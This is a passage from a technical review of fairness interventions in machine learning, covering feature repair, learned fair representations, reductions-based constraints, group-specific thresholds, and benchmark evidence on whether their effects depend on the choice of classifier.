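If no one can predict the group with an error at or below a certain threshold, no classifier that approves at least a share $\beta$ of the unprivileged group can break the rule. For $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.475.

As $\beta$ falls, the threshold approaches 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, and the test loses its usefulness. McNamara and colleagues show that a high BER alone does not limit how bad DI can be. Suppose 1 percent of the privileged group has a feature value that nobody in the unprivileged group has. A classifier that approves only these people has an SPD of −0.01, but its DI is 0, the worst possible value.

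### Two features that reveal the group together

The bound depends on the joint distribution of all the features, whereas the disparate impact remover aligns each feature separately. Two yes-or-no features are enough to show the difference. In this example they always match in the privileged group and always differ in the unprivileged one:

| Feature values | Unprivileged | Privileged |
|---|---|---|
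| 0 and 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 and 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 0% |

Each feature is 1 for half the people in each group, so the repair changes nothing. But the two features together determine each person's group, so the total variation distance between the groups is 1.

How much a classifier can exploit this depends on the rules it can represent. A linear rule can approve only the people whose features add up to 2, who make up half of the privileged group and none of the unprivileged group. This 50-point gap in approval rates is the largest a linear rule can produce, because no straight line separates the two feature pairs that match from the two that differ. A decision tree that tests one feature and then the other can approve exactly the people whose features match, which produces a gap of 100 points.

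What each classifier learns also depends on the labels. Suppose the groups are equally large, with base rates of 70 percent for the privileged group and 10 percent for the unprivileged group. Neither feature alone predicts the label, so an ideal logistic regression gives everyone a score of 0.40 and refuses them all, for an SPD of 0. The two-level tree approves the whole privileged group and refuses everyone else, for an SPD of −1. But the tree's first split doesn't increase purity, so a tree with a stopping rule that requires an improvement would never make that split and would also refuse everyone.

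Repairing all the features together solves the problem. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) describes a total repair that moves both groups to one common joint distribution while changing the data as little as possible, after which any classifier has a DI of 1. In this example, such a repair could set the second feature to ½ for everyone. The groups would become indistinguishable, but the second feature would no longer provide any information about the label. With dozens of features, the joint distributions are also much harder to estimate than the distribution of each feature alone.

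### What the bound leaves out

A small total variation distance limits SPD but not the equal opportunity difference (EOD), which compares only people whose true label is positive. Suppose a single feature is 1 for half of each group, so the distance is 0. If every qualified privileged applicant has a 1 and every qualified unprivileged applicant has a 0, a classifier that approves everyone with a 1 has an SPD of 0 and an EOD of −1. Madras and colleagues therefore derive a separate bound for true and false positive rates by comparing the groups' edited features separately among people with positive labels and among those with negative labels.

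Identical features also limit accuracy when base rates differ. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its approval rate and its base rate, so the two groups' error rates sum to at least the gap in base rates minus the gap in approval rates. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) derives bounds of this kind. On the Adult dataset, where the base rates of men and women differ by 19.45 points, a classifier with equal approval rates has error rates that sum to at least 19.45 percent.

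In Feldman and colleagues' experiments, how much a full repair reduced accuracy varied greatly between datasets. With a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes using the straight boundary with the widest margin, balanced accuracy fell from about 74 to 72 percent on Adult. On German Credit it fell from about 72 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

### Friedler and colleagues' benchmark

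Feldman and colleagues tried the repair with logistic regression, the linear SVM and naive Bayes. They presented the free choice of classifier as an advantage, but reported that the repair's performance differed substantially among the three. On Adult, for example, naive Bayes was more accurate than logistic regression at high levels of fairness. All three classifiers add up separate contributions from each feature, so none could represent the rule that the two-level tree used above.

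Three of the same researchers took part in a larger comparison that did include trees. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) posted *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* in 2018 and published it in 2019. It covers five datasets:

| Dataset | People | Prediction task | Protected attribute in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Passing a firefighters' promotion exam | Race |
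| Adult | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 | Race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good credit risk | Sex |
| COMPAS | 6,167 | Rearrest within two years | Race |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 4,010 | Rearrest for a violent crime within two years | Race |

Friedler and colleagues randomly split each dataset ten times into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. They applied the Feldman repair before running an SVM, a decision tree, naive Bayes and logistic regression. They ran each classifier with a full repair and with the values of $\lambda$, searched in steps of 0.05, that gave the best accuracy or the best DI. They also compared two ways of recording the protected attribute, one with all its categories and one with only "privileged" and "other".

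They concluded that the choice of classifier affected accuracy but not the fairness that the repair achieved. The SVM was a partial exception. It was consistently more accurate with two categories than with all of them, and its DI also varied with the number of categories. Friedler and colleagues suggest that the repair preserves more information when each group is larger.

This is the most direct evidence that the classifier doesn't matter after a feature repair, and it is more informative than Feldman and colleagues' own tests because it includes a decision tree. If pairs of features had strongly revealed the group, as in the example above, the tree could have shown a much larger gap than the logistic regression. But the conclusion comes from scatter plots that compare the two ways of recording the protected attribute. Friedler and colleagues don't report average fairness for each classifier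 or test the differences between classifiers.

Chance variation could also have hidden moderate differences. DI changed considerably from one random split to the next, and a Ricci test set has only about 39 people. Friedler and colleagues found the same instability in the other interventions they tested and recommended that researchers always report results over several splits. No intervention was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset.

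### Hidden information and stronger classifiers

The bound requires the error of the best possible predictor of the group, but a developer knows only the errors of the predictors they have tried. McNamara and colleagues point out that a company interested mainly in accuracy has a reason to test with a weak predictor, because a weak predictor makes the data look fair.

Methods that train a representation against an adversary face the same difficulty. In LAFTR, by Madras and colleagues, one neural network converts the features into a new representation while a second, the adversary, tries to predict each person's group from it. Training rewards the first network when the adversary fails. The gap is bounded for every later classifier if the adversary is optimal, but real adversaries have limited size and training time. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that later users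 with more powerful models may recover the protected attribute.

In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) trained five classifiers on several kinds of representation. The classifiers were logistic regression, an SVM, a random forest, and neural networks with one and two hidden layers. When the representation had been learned with an adversary, the gap was larger for more powerful classifiers.

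Standard scaling, an ordinary preparation step that subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, could also expose the hidden information. Some representations seemed fair because a network couldn't predict the group from them, but after scaling, a network of similar or lower complexity predicted it easily. Scaling is reversible and doesn't change the total variation distance, so the information must already have been there. Some of these representations led to larger gaps than the original features did without any intervention.

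Gupta and colleagues' method limits the mutual information between the representation and the group, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. They prove that this limits the SPD of any classifier that uses the representation. For every classifier they tried, their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and SPD than the alternatives did.

Two other comparisons found less dependence on the classifier. *Adversarial Stacked Auto-Encoders for Fair Representation Learning* (2021) gives the size of the SPD for two classifiers, averaged over five divisions of the data:

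| Dataset | Classifier | Original features | Learned representation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Adult | Random forest | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| German Credit | Random forest | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

On German Credit, the reduction is much larger for logistic regression, but that classifier also started with a larger gap. The final gaps differ by 3 points, less than their standard deviations of 4 and 5 points. This is expected when the representation, rather than the classifier, largely determines the final gap.

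*FARE* (2022) compares several representations on California census data, using four classifiers: a decision tree, a random forest, logistic regression and a small neural network. The general trends were the same with all four. The FARE method uses a tree to sort people into a limited number of cells, so a developer can count each group's share of every cell instead of relying on an adversary. Its accuracy came closest to the best achievable when the later classifier was also a tree.

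Even a bound computed from the data can fail on new people, because a representation may fit the training sample too closely. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called FRG, which trains a representation and an adversary on one part of the data and then measures the adversary's gap on a separate part. If the upper end of a confidence interval for that gap is below a limit the user chose, FRG returns the representation; otherwise it reports that it found no solution. On three datasets with two or three prediction tasks each, six earlier methods either exceeded the limit at least 10 percent of the time or predicted less well than FRG. FRG's guarantee still assumes that its adversary is close to the best possible one.

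### Recent tests of the two original methods

Recent benchmarks have rated both the disparate impact remover and learned fair representations poorly, though not always for good reasons. Oldfield and colleagues reported that the remover left SPD at −0.195 on Adult and concluded that it had little effect. But they computed that figure from the labels, which the remover never edits, so it couldn't have changed. Their published results for trained classifiers cover only logistic regression with reweighing, so they don't test the remover.

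Their figures do show a problem with learned fair representations, which in AIF360 also produce new labels. The number of positive labels fell from 11,687 to 4,664 on Adult and from 2,795 to 161 on COMPAS. On German Credit, all 1,000 labels became positive, so a classifier trained on them would approve everyone.

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) did vary the classifier, training XGBoost, logistic regression and random forests on four datasets with 20 random seeds. They mainly studied synthetic data made with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individuals. The remover changed little on such data and occasionally made both fairness and accuracy slightly worse. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that their uniform data preparation didn't meet the method's requirements. Part of the reason may be that the remover can't properly align yes-or-no columns.

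Learned fair representations often brought both SPD and EOD close to 0, but with a large loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, the method sometimes eliminated one of the two classes, so no classifier could be trained. The total variation bound doesn't guarantee a small EOD, and a small EOD may only mean that the classifiers gave nearly everyone the same decision. The types of intervention compared in broadly the same way for all three classifiers, although the results for logistic regression varied more on Adult.

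A newer approach edits the training data but not the features of new applicants, so the bound no longer applies. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) adjust the training data so that the protected attribute can influence the label only through features that the user considers legitimate. The fairness guarantee assumes that the classifier closely reproduces the distribution of its training data.

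Zheng and colleagues tested this with a random forest and a neural network, measuring discrimination by comparing the groups' odds of approval among people with the same legitimate features. When they treated some useful features as illegitimate, the method reduced discrimination by 80 percent on Adult but only 46 percent on COMPAS. They suspect that powerful classifiers pick up accidental correlations in a dataset as small as COMPAS. When they drew a larger training set from the adjusted COMPAS distribution, the neural network's improvement was comparable to its improvement on the other datasets.

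## Fairness constraints during training and thresholds after it

Pre-processing leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so a researcher can apply one intervention to several classifiers and compare the effects. Many interventions that act during training do not allow this comparison, because they change a step that only some classifiers have.

### Interventions tied to one kind of classifier

The prejudice remover adds a penalty to the training loss of a logistic regression. An ordinary decision tree chooses its splits one at a time, and nearest neighbours has no training loss, so the penalty cannot be added to either.

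Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a predictor against an adversary like LAFTR's, but this adversary uses the predictor's output. Each step adjusts the predictor's weights slightly to make the predictor more accurate and the adversary less accurate. Finding that adjustment requires a gradient, which neural networks and logistic regressions have. A tree doesn't have one because its predictions change in jumps.

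Discrimination-aware trees, from Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, change the rule for choosing splits. The method measures each split's information gain twice, once for the label and once for the protected attribute, as described in *A Comprehensive Review and Benchmarking of Fairness-Aware Variants of Machine Learning Models* (Raftopoulos, Fazakis and colleagues, 2025). In the loan example, splitting the 100 applicants by group gains 0.12 bits about repayment and 0.97 bits about group membership. Subtracting the gain about group membership from the gain about repayment gives −0.85, so the tree would avoid this split. Adding the two gains gives 1.10, so the tree would strongly favor it.

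Surprisingly, adding worked best, in combination with a second step that changes the decisions of some leaves to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy. This is probably because leaves containing only one group are easier to correct. Approving a leaf of ten unprivileged applicants raises that group's approval rate by 25 points. If the leaf also contains ten privileged applicants, approving everyone closes the gap by only 8 points.

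Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) note in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* that model-specific methods can be more effective than general ones but do not carry over to other models. Classifier dependence is undefined for these methods because there is no effect in a second classifier to compare with the first. A developer who switches from a prejudice remover to a discrimination-aware tree changes both the classifier and the intervention.

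### A constraint that works with many classifiers

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues found a way to impose a fairness constraint during training without changing the learning algorithm in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). Their method trains an ordinary classifier repeatedly, with different weights and sometimes different labels each time. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on debiasing methods, lists one version of the method as compatible with any learner that produces 0–1 predictions. The learner must also use sample weights, which excludes scikit-learn's nearest neighbours classifier.

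The constraint can be equal approval rates or *equalised odds*, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. For equal approval rates, each mistake costs 1, and approving anyone in group $s$ costs an additional $\delta_s$, which can be negative:

$$C^{\text{refuse}} = \mathbf{1}\{y = 1\}, \qquad C^{\text{approve}} = \mathbf{1}\{y = 0\} + \delta_s$$

The cheaper decision becomes the person's label for that round, and the difference between the two costs becomes the weight.

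The adjustments start at 0, so the first round trains the original classifier. Suppose it approves 20 percent of the unprivileged loan applicants, 60 percent of the privileged ones and 44 percent overall. The algorithm then makes approval cheaper for the group below 44 percent and more expensive for the group above it. With a learning rate of 2, a limit of 1 on the total penalty and no tolerance for gaps, the adjustments come to −0.40 and +0.27:

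| Group and label | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Label for round 2 | Weight | Weight under reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged, would repay | 1 | −0.40 | Positive | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Unprivileged, would default | 0 | 0.60 | Negative | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Privileged, would repay | 1 | 0.27 | Positive | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Privileged, would default | 0 | 1.27 | Negative | 1.27 | 1.50 |

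The second round trains the classifier on these weights, measures its approval rates and updates the adjustments. If the gap persists, the adjustment for unprivileged applicants may fall below −1. Approving those who would default then incurs a smaller penalty than refusing them, so their labels become positive. The method therefore begins by changing weights, as reweighing does, and can end up changing labels, as massaging does, but it bases each change on the classifier's predictions. Reweighing sets its weights from the labels before training, which is how it made Ionescu and colleagues' decision tree overshoot.

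The final model is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. For each new applicant, it draws one classifier and uses that classifier's decision. This version is called exponentiated gradient, after the formula that updates the penalties. AIF360 limits it to 50 rounds by default and removes the protected attribute from the features.

An ideal classifier that knows each person's group and probability of repaying, $p$, approves when approval has the lower expected cost, which means when

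$$p > \frac{1 + \delta_s}{2}$$

In the second round, that gives a cut-off of 0.30 for unprivileged applicants and 0.63 for privileged ones. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves more generally that the most accurate fair classifier is the most accurate unconstrained one with corrected cut-offs. If the classifier doesn't know the person's group, the correction depends on their probability of belonging to each group.

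### Weak and memorising learners

Agarwal and colleagues guarantee that the mixture is nearly as accurate as the best fair mixture of classifiers *of the chosen type*. If the learner is weak, even that best mixture may be poor. Suppose the learner can produce only the original loan classifier, with its gap of 40 points, and a rule that refuses every applicant. An even mixture of the two has a gap of 20 points, and the gap disappears only when the mixture refuses everyone.

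The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round. Naive Bayes estimates frequencies and doesn't minimise error directly, so it may return a worse classifier.

An equalised-odds constraint has no effect on a learner that memorises its training data. The learner's true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups of the training data, so there is no gap to correct. The adjustments stay at 0 and training returns the original classifier, whose error rates on new people can still be very unequal between the groups.

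Under a constraint on approval rates, memorised predictions do show a gap, because the base rates are 25 and 67 percent. Changing the weights does not change these predictions, so the adjustment for unprivileged applicants keeps falling until it passes −1, which changes the labels of those who would default. The learner then approves all the unprivileged applicants, which reverses the gap. Parity requires mixing the two classifiers and using the second five-ninths of the time. The mixture approves every unprivileged applicant the first classifier predicts will repay, and five-ninths of the others at random, regardless of how likely each is to repay.

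Agarwal and colleagues' bound for new data reflects this danger. For most types of classifier, the possible violation shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so the error term doubles for a group a quarter as large. The bound also grows with the classifier's flexibility, and it guarantees nothing for a learner that can memorise any set of labels. *FIFA* (2022) combines the reductions approach with a training method designed to make fairness carry over to new data, and reports a significant improvement over the same approach with the usual loss.

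### Exponentiated gradient with three base learners

Raftopoulos and colleagues ran exponentiated gradient with naive Bayes, a decision tree and logistic regression on seven datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation and default settings. The table covers six of the datasets. Each cell gives accuracy, then the sizes of the gaps in true and false positive rates in percentage points.

| Dataset | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
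|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 61.9%; 1.5, 1.3 | 81.9%; 6.4, 9.9 | 84.3%; 2.9, 1.7 |
| Bank marketing (age) | 82.1%; 3.5, 1.5 | 88.9%; 2.4, 0.5 | 91.2%; 2.7, 0.5 |
| Titanic survival (sex) | 46.1%; 7.4, 33.5 | 82.5%; 57.9, 34.5 | 78.1%; 22.3, 8.6 |
| German Credit (age) | 62.7%; 9.3, 12.5 | 67.5%; 9.4, 6.7 | 74.9%; 9.2, 13.4 |
| MBA admission (gender) | 84.9%; 1.6, 0.2 | 79.7%; 10.1, 2.0 | 85.3%; 1.2, 0.1 |
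| Law school | 83.5%; 1.0, 3.9 | 85.9%; 0.6, 3.8 | 90.8%; 0.2, 4.7 |

Raftopoulos and colleagues don't name the constraint, but it appears to be equalised odds, because logistic regression on Adult still has a 10.4-point gap in positive predictions but only small gaps in error rates.

The decision tree's results on Adult match what an equalised-odds constraint would produce in a learner that memorises its training data, which scikit-learn's default tree can do because it has no stopping rule. The tree's gap in positive predictions is 18.5 points, close to the 19.45-point gap in the labels, and its gap in false positive rates is almost six times that of logistic regression. The standard deviations are about half a point, so chance can't explain that difference. On Titanic, which has only 891 passengers, the tree's gaps are very large.

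Naive Bayes has small gaps on Adult, but its accuracy of 61.9 percent is far below the 76.1 percent from predicting a low income for everyone. The constraint may not be the cause of the low accuracy, since two other fair versions of naive Bayes scored below 59 percent on the same data.

Raftopoulos and colleagues didn't run the three classifiers without the constraint, so their results show the final gaps but not how much the constraint changed them. The gaps on bank marketing may have been small even without it. On MBA admission, logistic regression is only 0.1 points more accurate than giving everyone the same prediction, and it may be almost perfectly fair because it gives nearly everyone the same prediction.

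The same caution applies to AdaFair, a boosting method with a built-in fairness constraint, which they recommend where fairness is non-negotiable. On Adult and German Credit, its gaps between groups in positive predictions and error rates are all 0, and its accuracy equals the share of the larger class, so it must have predicted that class for everyone. On Titanic, those gaps are all 1.0, which is possible only if the model gave all the women one prediction and all the men the other.

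### A separate cut-off for each group

Group-specific thresholds leave the trained model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group. To equalise approval rates at 40 percent, for example, a bank approves the highest-scoring 40 percent of each group. This works with almost any scores, even random numbers. On the data used to set the cut-offs, every classifier therefore finishes with a gap of about 0, and the effect of the intervention equals the size of the classifier's starting gap. Classifiers still differ in how accurate their decisions are after the thresholds are applied.

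*Fairness Theatre* (2026) tuned a single cut-off for all groups to improve fairness. This produced only modest changes, because one cut-off can't equalise positive rates when the groups' base rates differ.

Equalised odds is more demanding, but Hardt, Price and Srebro showed in 2016 that random adjustments to a fixed score can achieve it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this result as central to the field. In the loan example, the true and false positive rates are 0.50 and 0.10 for unprivileged applicants, and 0.80 and 0.20 for privileged ones. If the bank has only these decisions and no scores, it can randomly approve 3.2 percent of the refused unprivileged applicants and randomly refuse 35.5 percent of the approved privileged ones. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.516 and a false positive rate of 0.129, but accuracy falls from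 80 to 69 percent.

If the bank had the underlying scores, it could also move the cut-offs, which would usually reduce accuracy less. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) describes which pairs of true and false positive rates are possible for a group. Each cut-off gives one pair, and choosing randomly between cut-offs gives the pairs in between. Equalised odds requires a pair that both groups can reach. A more informative score makes better pairs available, so the accuracy lost to achieve parity depends on the choice of classifier. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) likewise found that the accuracy lost depended on the underlying model.

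Because of sampling error, cut-offs that equalize approval rates in one sample may not equalize them among new applicants. If a bank sets cut-offs for a 40 percent approval rate using 200 people from each group, the gap between the two groups' approval rates among future applicants has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. This figure is the same for every classifier that was not trained on those 400 people and gives scores without ties, because the method uses only people's ranks.

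### Why coarse scores need randomisation

With five neighbours, a nearest-neighbour score has only six possible values. Suppose they are distributed like this:

| Score | Share of unprivileged | Approved at this cut-off | Share of privileged | Approved at this cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 13% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 25% | 24% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 45% | 20% | 80% |
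| 0.2 | 25% | 70% | 12% | 92% |
| 0.0 | 30% | 100% | 8% | 100% |

The only approval rate in both columns is 100 percent, so the bank must approve everyone or no one to equalise the rates. The closest other match is 13 and 16 percent, at which the bank would refuse most applicants. A cut-off between the possible values, such as 0.5, has the same effect as 0.6.

Randomising decisions at a single score allows approval rates between those in the rows. To approve 40 percent of each group, the bank approves all unprivileged applicants who score at least 0.6, who make up 25 percent, and a random three-quarters of those who score 0.4. Among privileged applicants, it approves everyone who scores at least 0.8 and a random one in six of those who score 0.6. Both groups then have exactly the same approval rate, but two people from the same group with the same score can receive different decisions.

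A logistic regression with several continuous features gives nearly everyone a different score, so thresholds can equalise approval rates almost exactly without randomisation. A fully grown tree gives only the scores 0 and 1, so a threshold can approve only everyone, no one, or those who score 1. Any other approval rate requires random decisions.

### Is post-processing as good as a constraint during training?

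Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with group-specific thresholds, using logistic regression and gradient boosting on four datasets. The thresholds removed the gaps, but sometimes made more errors than their method did at a similar level of fairness.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that many such comparisons had put thresholds at a disadvantage. Researchers usually required thresholds to achieve exact equality while allowing their own methods a small gap, and the methods often started from models of different accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. To show how good the scores of a model trained with a fairness constraint are, they also introduced "unprocessing", which resets the model's thresholds to maximise accuracy alone.

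Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on five large datasets from US census surveys and one from a medical survey, MEPS. The models used gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks or logistic regression, either alone or with one of five fairness methods. Not every method worked with every classifier, so there were 20 combinations, each with 50 random settings per evaluation. On each dataset, they chose the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and applied thresholds to it. In all cases, this model matched or beat every other model at every level of equalised odds, within the 95 percent confidence intervals.

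The best model on each of the five census datasets used gradient boosting. Two of these models were trained without a fairness method, two with the correlation remover, and one with a version of the reductions approach. On the two datasets that Cruz and Hardt show in most detail, no logistic regression model combined high accuracy with small gaps. The choice of classifier therefore greatly affected the final result, mainly through the accuracy of the scores.

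The theory behind this result requires scores close to the true probabilities, which gradient boosting can probably provide on large tables of data. Cruz and Hardt note that they didn't test images or text, and that other researchers had constructed cases where thresholds are not optimal. On MEPS, with about 49,000 people, the confidence intervals were wide. Unlike the reductions approach, thresholds require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

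Later comparisons mostly agree. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that constraints during training can give higher accuracy but usually can't reach the same level of fairness as post-processing, probably because the training problem is harder to solve. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), adjusting the decisions of an ordinary logistic regression on Adult gave clearly better trade-offs than a method that built fairness into the regression's training.

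### Thresholds in eight evaluations

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026), Narla tested a standard threshold program from the Fairlearn library in eight evaluations, two of which use the same law-school data. Narla varied the base classifier, using logistic regression and gradient boosting in all eight evaluations and random forests in five.

The table shows the largest gap in positive prediction rates between any two groups, before and after the program equalised those rates. It omits the second law-school evaluation and, for COMPAS and census income, includes only groups with at least 30 people in the test data.

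| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
| COMPAS | 0.385 → 0.187 | 0.202 → 0.163 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Census income | 0.301 → 0.114 | 0.276 → 0.177 | 0.302 → 0.078 |
| Student grades | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |
| MEPS | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Consumer loans | 0.018 → 0.019 | not tested | 0.024 → 0.018 |
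| Agricultural loans | 0.005 → 0.016 | not tested | 0.009 → 0.031 |

Narla's headline figures count groups of every size. By that count, the intervention reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05. Tiny groups caused four of the five failures to reduce a large gap. On COMPAS, for example, logistic regression and the random forest both ended with a gap of 0.714, which is 5/7, and the test data included exactly seven Asian defendants. Without the tiny groups, the gap shrank in 13 of the 14 cases.

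The random forest's failures on student grades and MEPS have another cause. Narla set the cut-offs on the same data used to train the models, which the forest had almost memorised. Its training accuracy was 100 percent on student grades and 99.6 percent on MEPS. When Narla set the cut-offs on separate data, the forest's gap fell from 0.235 to 0.007 on student grades and from 0.086 to 0.037 on MEPS. The apparent classifier dependence was therefore largely a result of how the cut-offs were set. For the other two classifiers, using separate data made the improvements somewhat smaller.

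Memorisation may also explain the forest's results under an equalised-odds constraint. On the law-school data, the forest's gap in error rates fell only from 0.524 to 0.472, while the gap fell from 0.543 to 0.061 for logistic regression and from 0.518 to 0.016 for gradient boosting. If the forest makes almost no mistakes on its training data, there is almost no gap there for the program to correct.

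The harm in the agricultural loans has a different explanation. The original gradient boosting model predicted default for only about 2 percent of businesses of any type, so the gap between types could only be small. The threshold program raised those rates to between 16 and 19 percent because it maximises balanced accuracy, although only 5 percent of the loans defaulted. The gap tripled in percentage points, but the ratio of the rates for partnerships and corporations moved from 0.65 to 1.04, much closer to parity. In the consumer loans, gradient boosting reached near-parity between income groups by predicting default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every group, twice the actual rate.

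These results reflect both a fairness constraint and a change in what the thresholds maximise, and Narla acknowledges that the study can't separate the two. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), thresholds reduced accuracy in the worst-off group by 13.3 points but balanced accuracy by only 3.2, so much of the apparent harm came from the change of objective.

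The same problem affects comparisons of the accuracy lost to reach parity. On the law-school data, all three classifiers closed at least 96 percent of the gap in positive predictions, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points for gradient boosting, 14.8 for logistic regression and only 1.0 for the random forest. The forest's memorised training scores may have kept its cut-offs from moving as far. If so, it might lose more accuracy with cut-offs set on separate data.

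## What benchmarks across many classifiers show

Some of the differences between classifiers described so far came from the experimental procedure, as with the random forest whose cut-offs Narla first set on the forest's own training data. Others came from a single split of the data and may be due to chance. Benchmarks that test several classifiers with the same interventions could show which differences really depend on the classifier, but few are designed in a way that allows this.

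### Testing for classifier dependence

A sound test uses the same data splits for every classifier and the same rule for choosing cut-offs. The researcher computes the intervention's effect separately for each classifier and split, so that the values before and after come from the same people. After repeating this on many splits, the researcher tests whether the effects differ between classifiers.

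For classifiers $a$ and $b$, each split $i$ gives one difference between effects:

$$D_i = E_{a,i} - E_{b,i}$$

The effect depends on the classifier if the average of these differences is far from 0 relative to its standard error. With $R$ splits and a standard deviation of $s_D$, the usual standard error is $s_D/\sqrt{R}$. That is too small here, because the splits reuse the same people. A common correction is

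$$SE = s_D\sqrt{\frac{1}{R} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

With 50 splits into 70 percent training and 30 percent test data, the corrected value is nearly five times the usual one. Adding splits shrinks only the first term, so beyond a certain point only more data can make the comparison more precise.

With more than two classifiers, a researcher can fit a statistical model that adds up terms for the split, the classifier, the intervention, and the combination of classifier and intervention. The last term, the *interaction*, measures how much the intervention's effect depends on the classifier.

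An intervention can have a significant effect in one classifier and not in another even if its true effect is the same in both. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.05 in a logistic regression and 0.03 in a tree, each with a standard error of 0.02. Only the first is significant at the usual 5 percent level. But if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance could easily produce it.

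Some large benchmarks can't test whether an intervention's effect depends on the classifier, because they hardly vary the classifier. *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) covers nine interventions from AIF360 and 50 combinations of them, but its in-processing interventions all suit linear models, and it uses default settings for every intervention. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) warn that interventions are sensitive to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), random seeds and feature selection, so a comparison in a single setup can unfairly favour some interventions.

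### How large chance differences are

Suppose a test set contains 100 people with positive labels in each group, and the classifier's true positive rate is 0.7 in both. The true EOD is 0, but the standard error of the measured EOD is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} = 0.065$$

In about a third of such test sets, this perfectly fair classifier would appear to have a gap of more than 6.5 points. A test set containing 30 percent of Adult has about 530 high-earning women and 3,000 high-earning men, which reduces the standard error to about 2 points. With 30 percent of German Credit, the standard error is about 7 points.

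Measuring EOD on the same people before and after the intervention reduces the noise. Suppose reweighing changes 5 of the 100 decisions for unprivileged people from refusal to approval, and 5 of the 100 for privileged people from approval to refusal. EOD changes by 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.03. The standard error would be about 0.09 if the two measurements used different people. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test cases, and training on a different sample would add more variation.

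### Seventeen methods and seven models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods, some of them versions of the same intervention, on eight tasks from five datasets. They used seven models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. They didn't test standalone decision trees, naive Bayes or nearest neighbours, so their results can't confirm or refute the most unusual findings of Blow and colleagues. They repeated each of the 938 combinations of method, task and model on 50 random splits.

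On average, fairness improved significantly in 46 percent of the combinations. The figure was 59 percent for SPD, 52 percent for EOD, 50 percent for AOD and 24 percent for the difference between the groups' overall error rates. Accuracy fell significantly in 66 percent of the combinations.

To compare the models, Chen and colleagues tested each intervention against a crude baseline, which replaces some of the original model's predictions at random with the most common class. This baseline narrows the gap between groups but makes the predictions worse. An intervention achieves a "good trade-off" if it narrows the gap and loses less predictive performance than the baseline. The trade-off is "inverted" if performance improves but the gap widens.

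| Model | Good trade-offs |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 39% |
| Random forest | 27% |

The support vector machine and the neural networks also had more good trade-offs and fewer inverted ones than the random forest. The shares of other outcomes were similar in all seven models. Chen and colleagues concluded that the effectiveness of interventions depends on the model, the task, the protected attribute and the metrics.

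Each model's percentage comes from about 6,700 runs, so the choice of splits is unlikely to explain a difference of 12 points. But the percentages don't measure the size of the effects. A run counts as inverted if performance rises and the gap widens, however slightly. If an intervention barely changes the forest's predictions, chance will produce some inverted results. The forest's lower share of good trade-offs might therefore mean that it responds weakly to interventions, as it did to reweighing in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, rather than that they often harm it.

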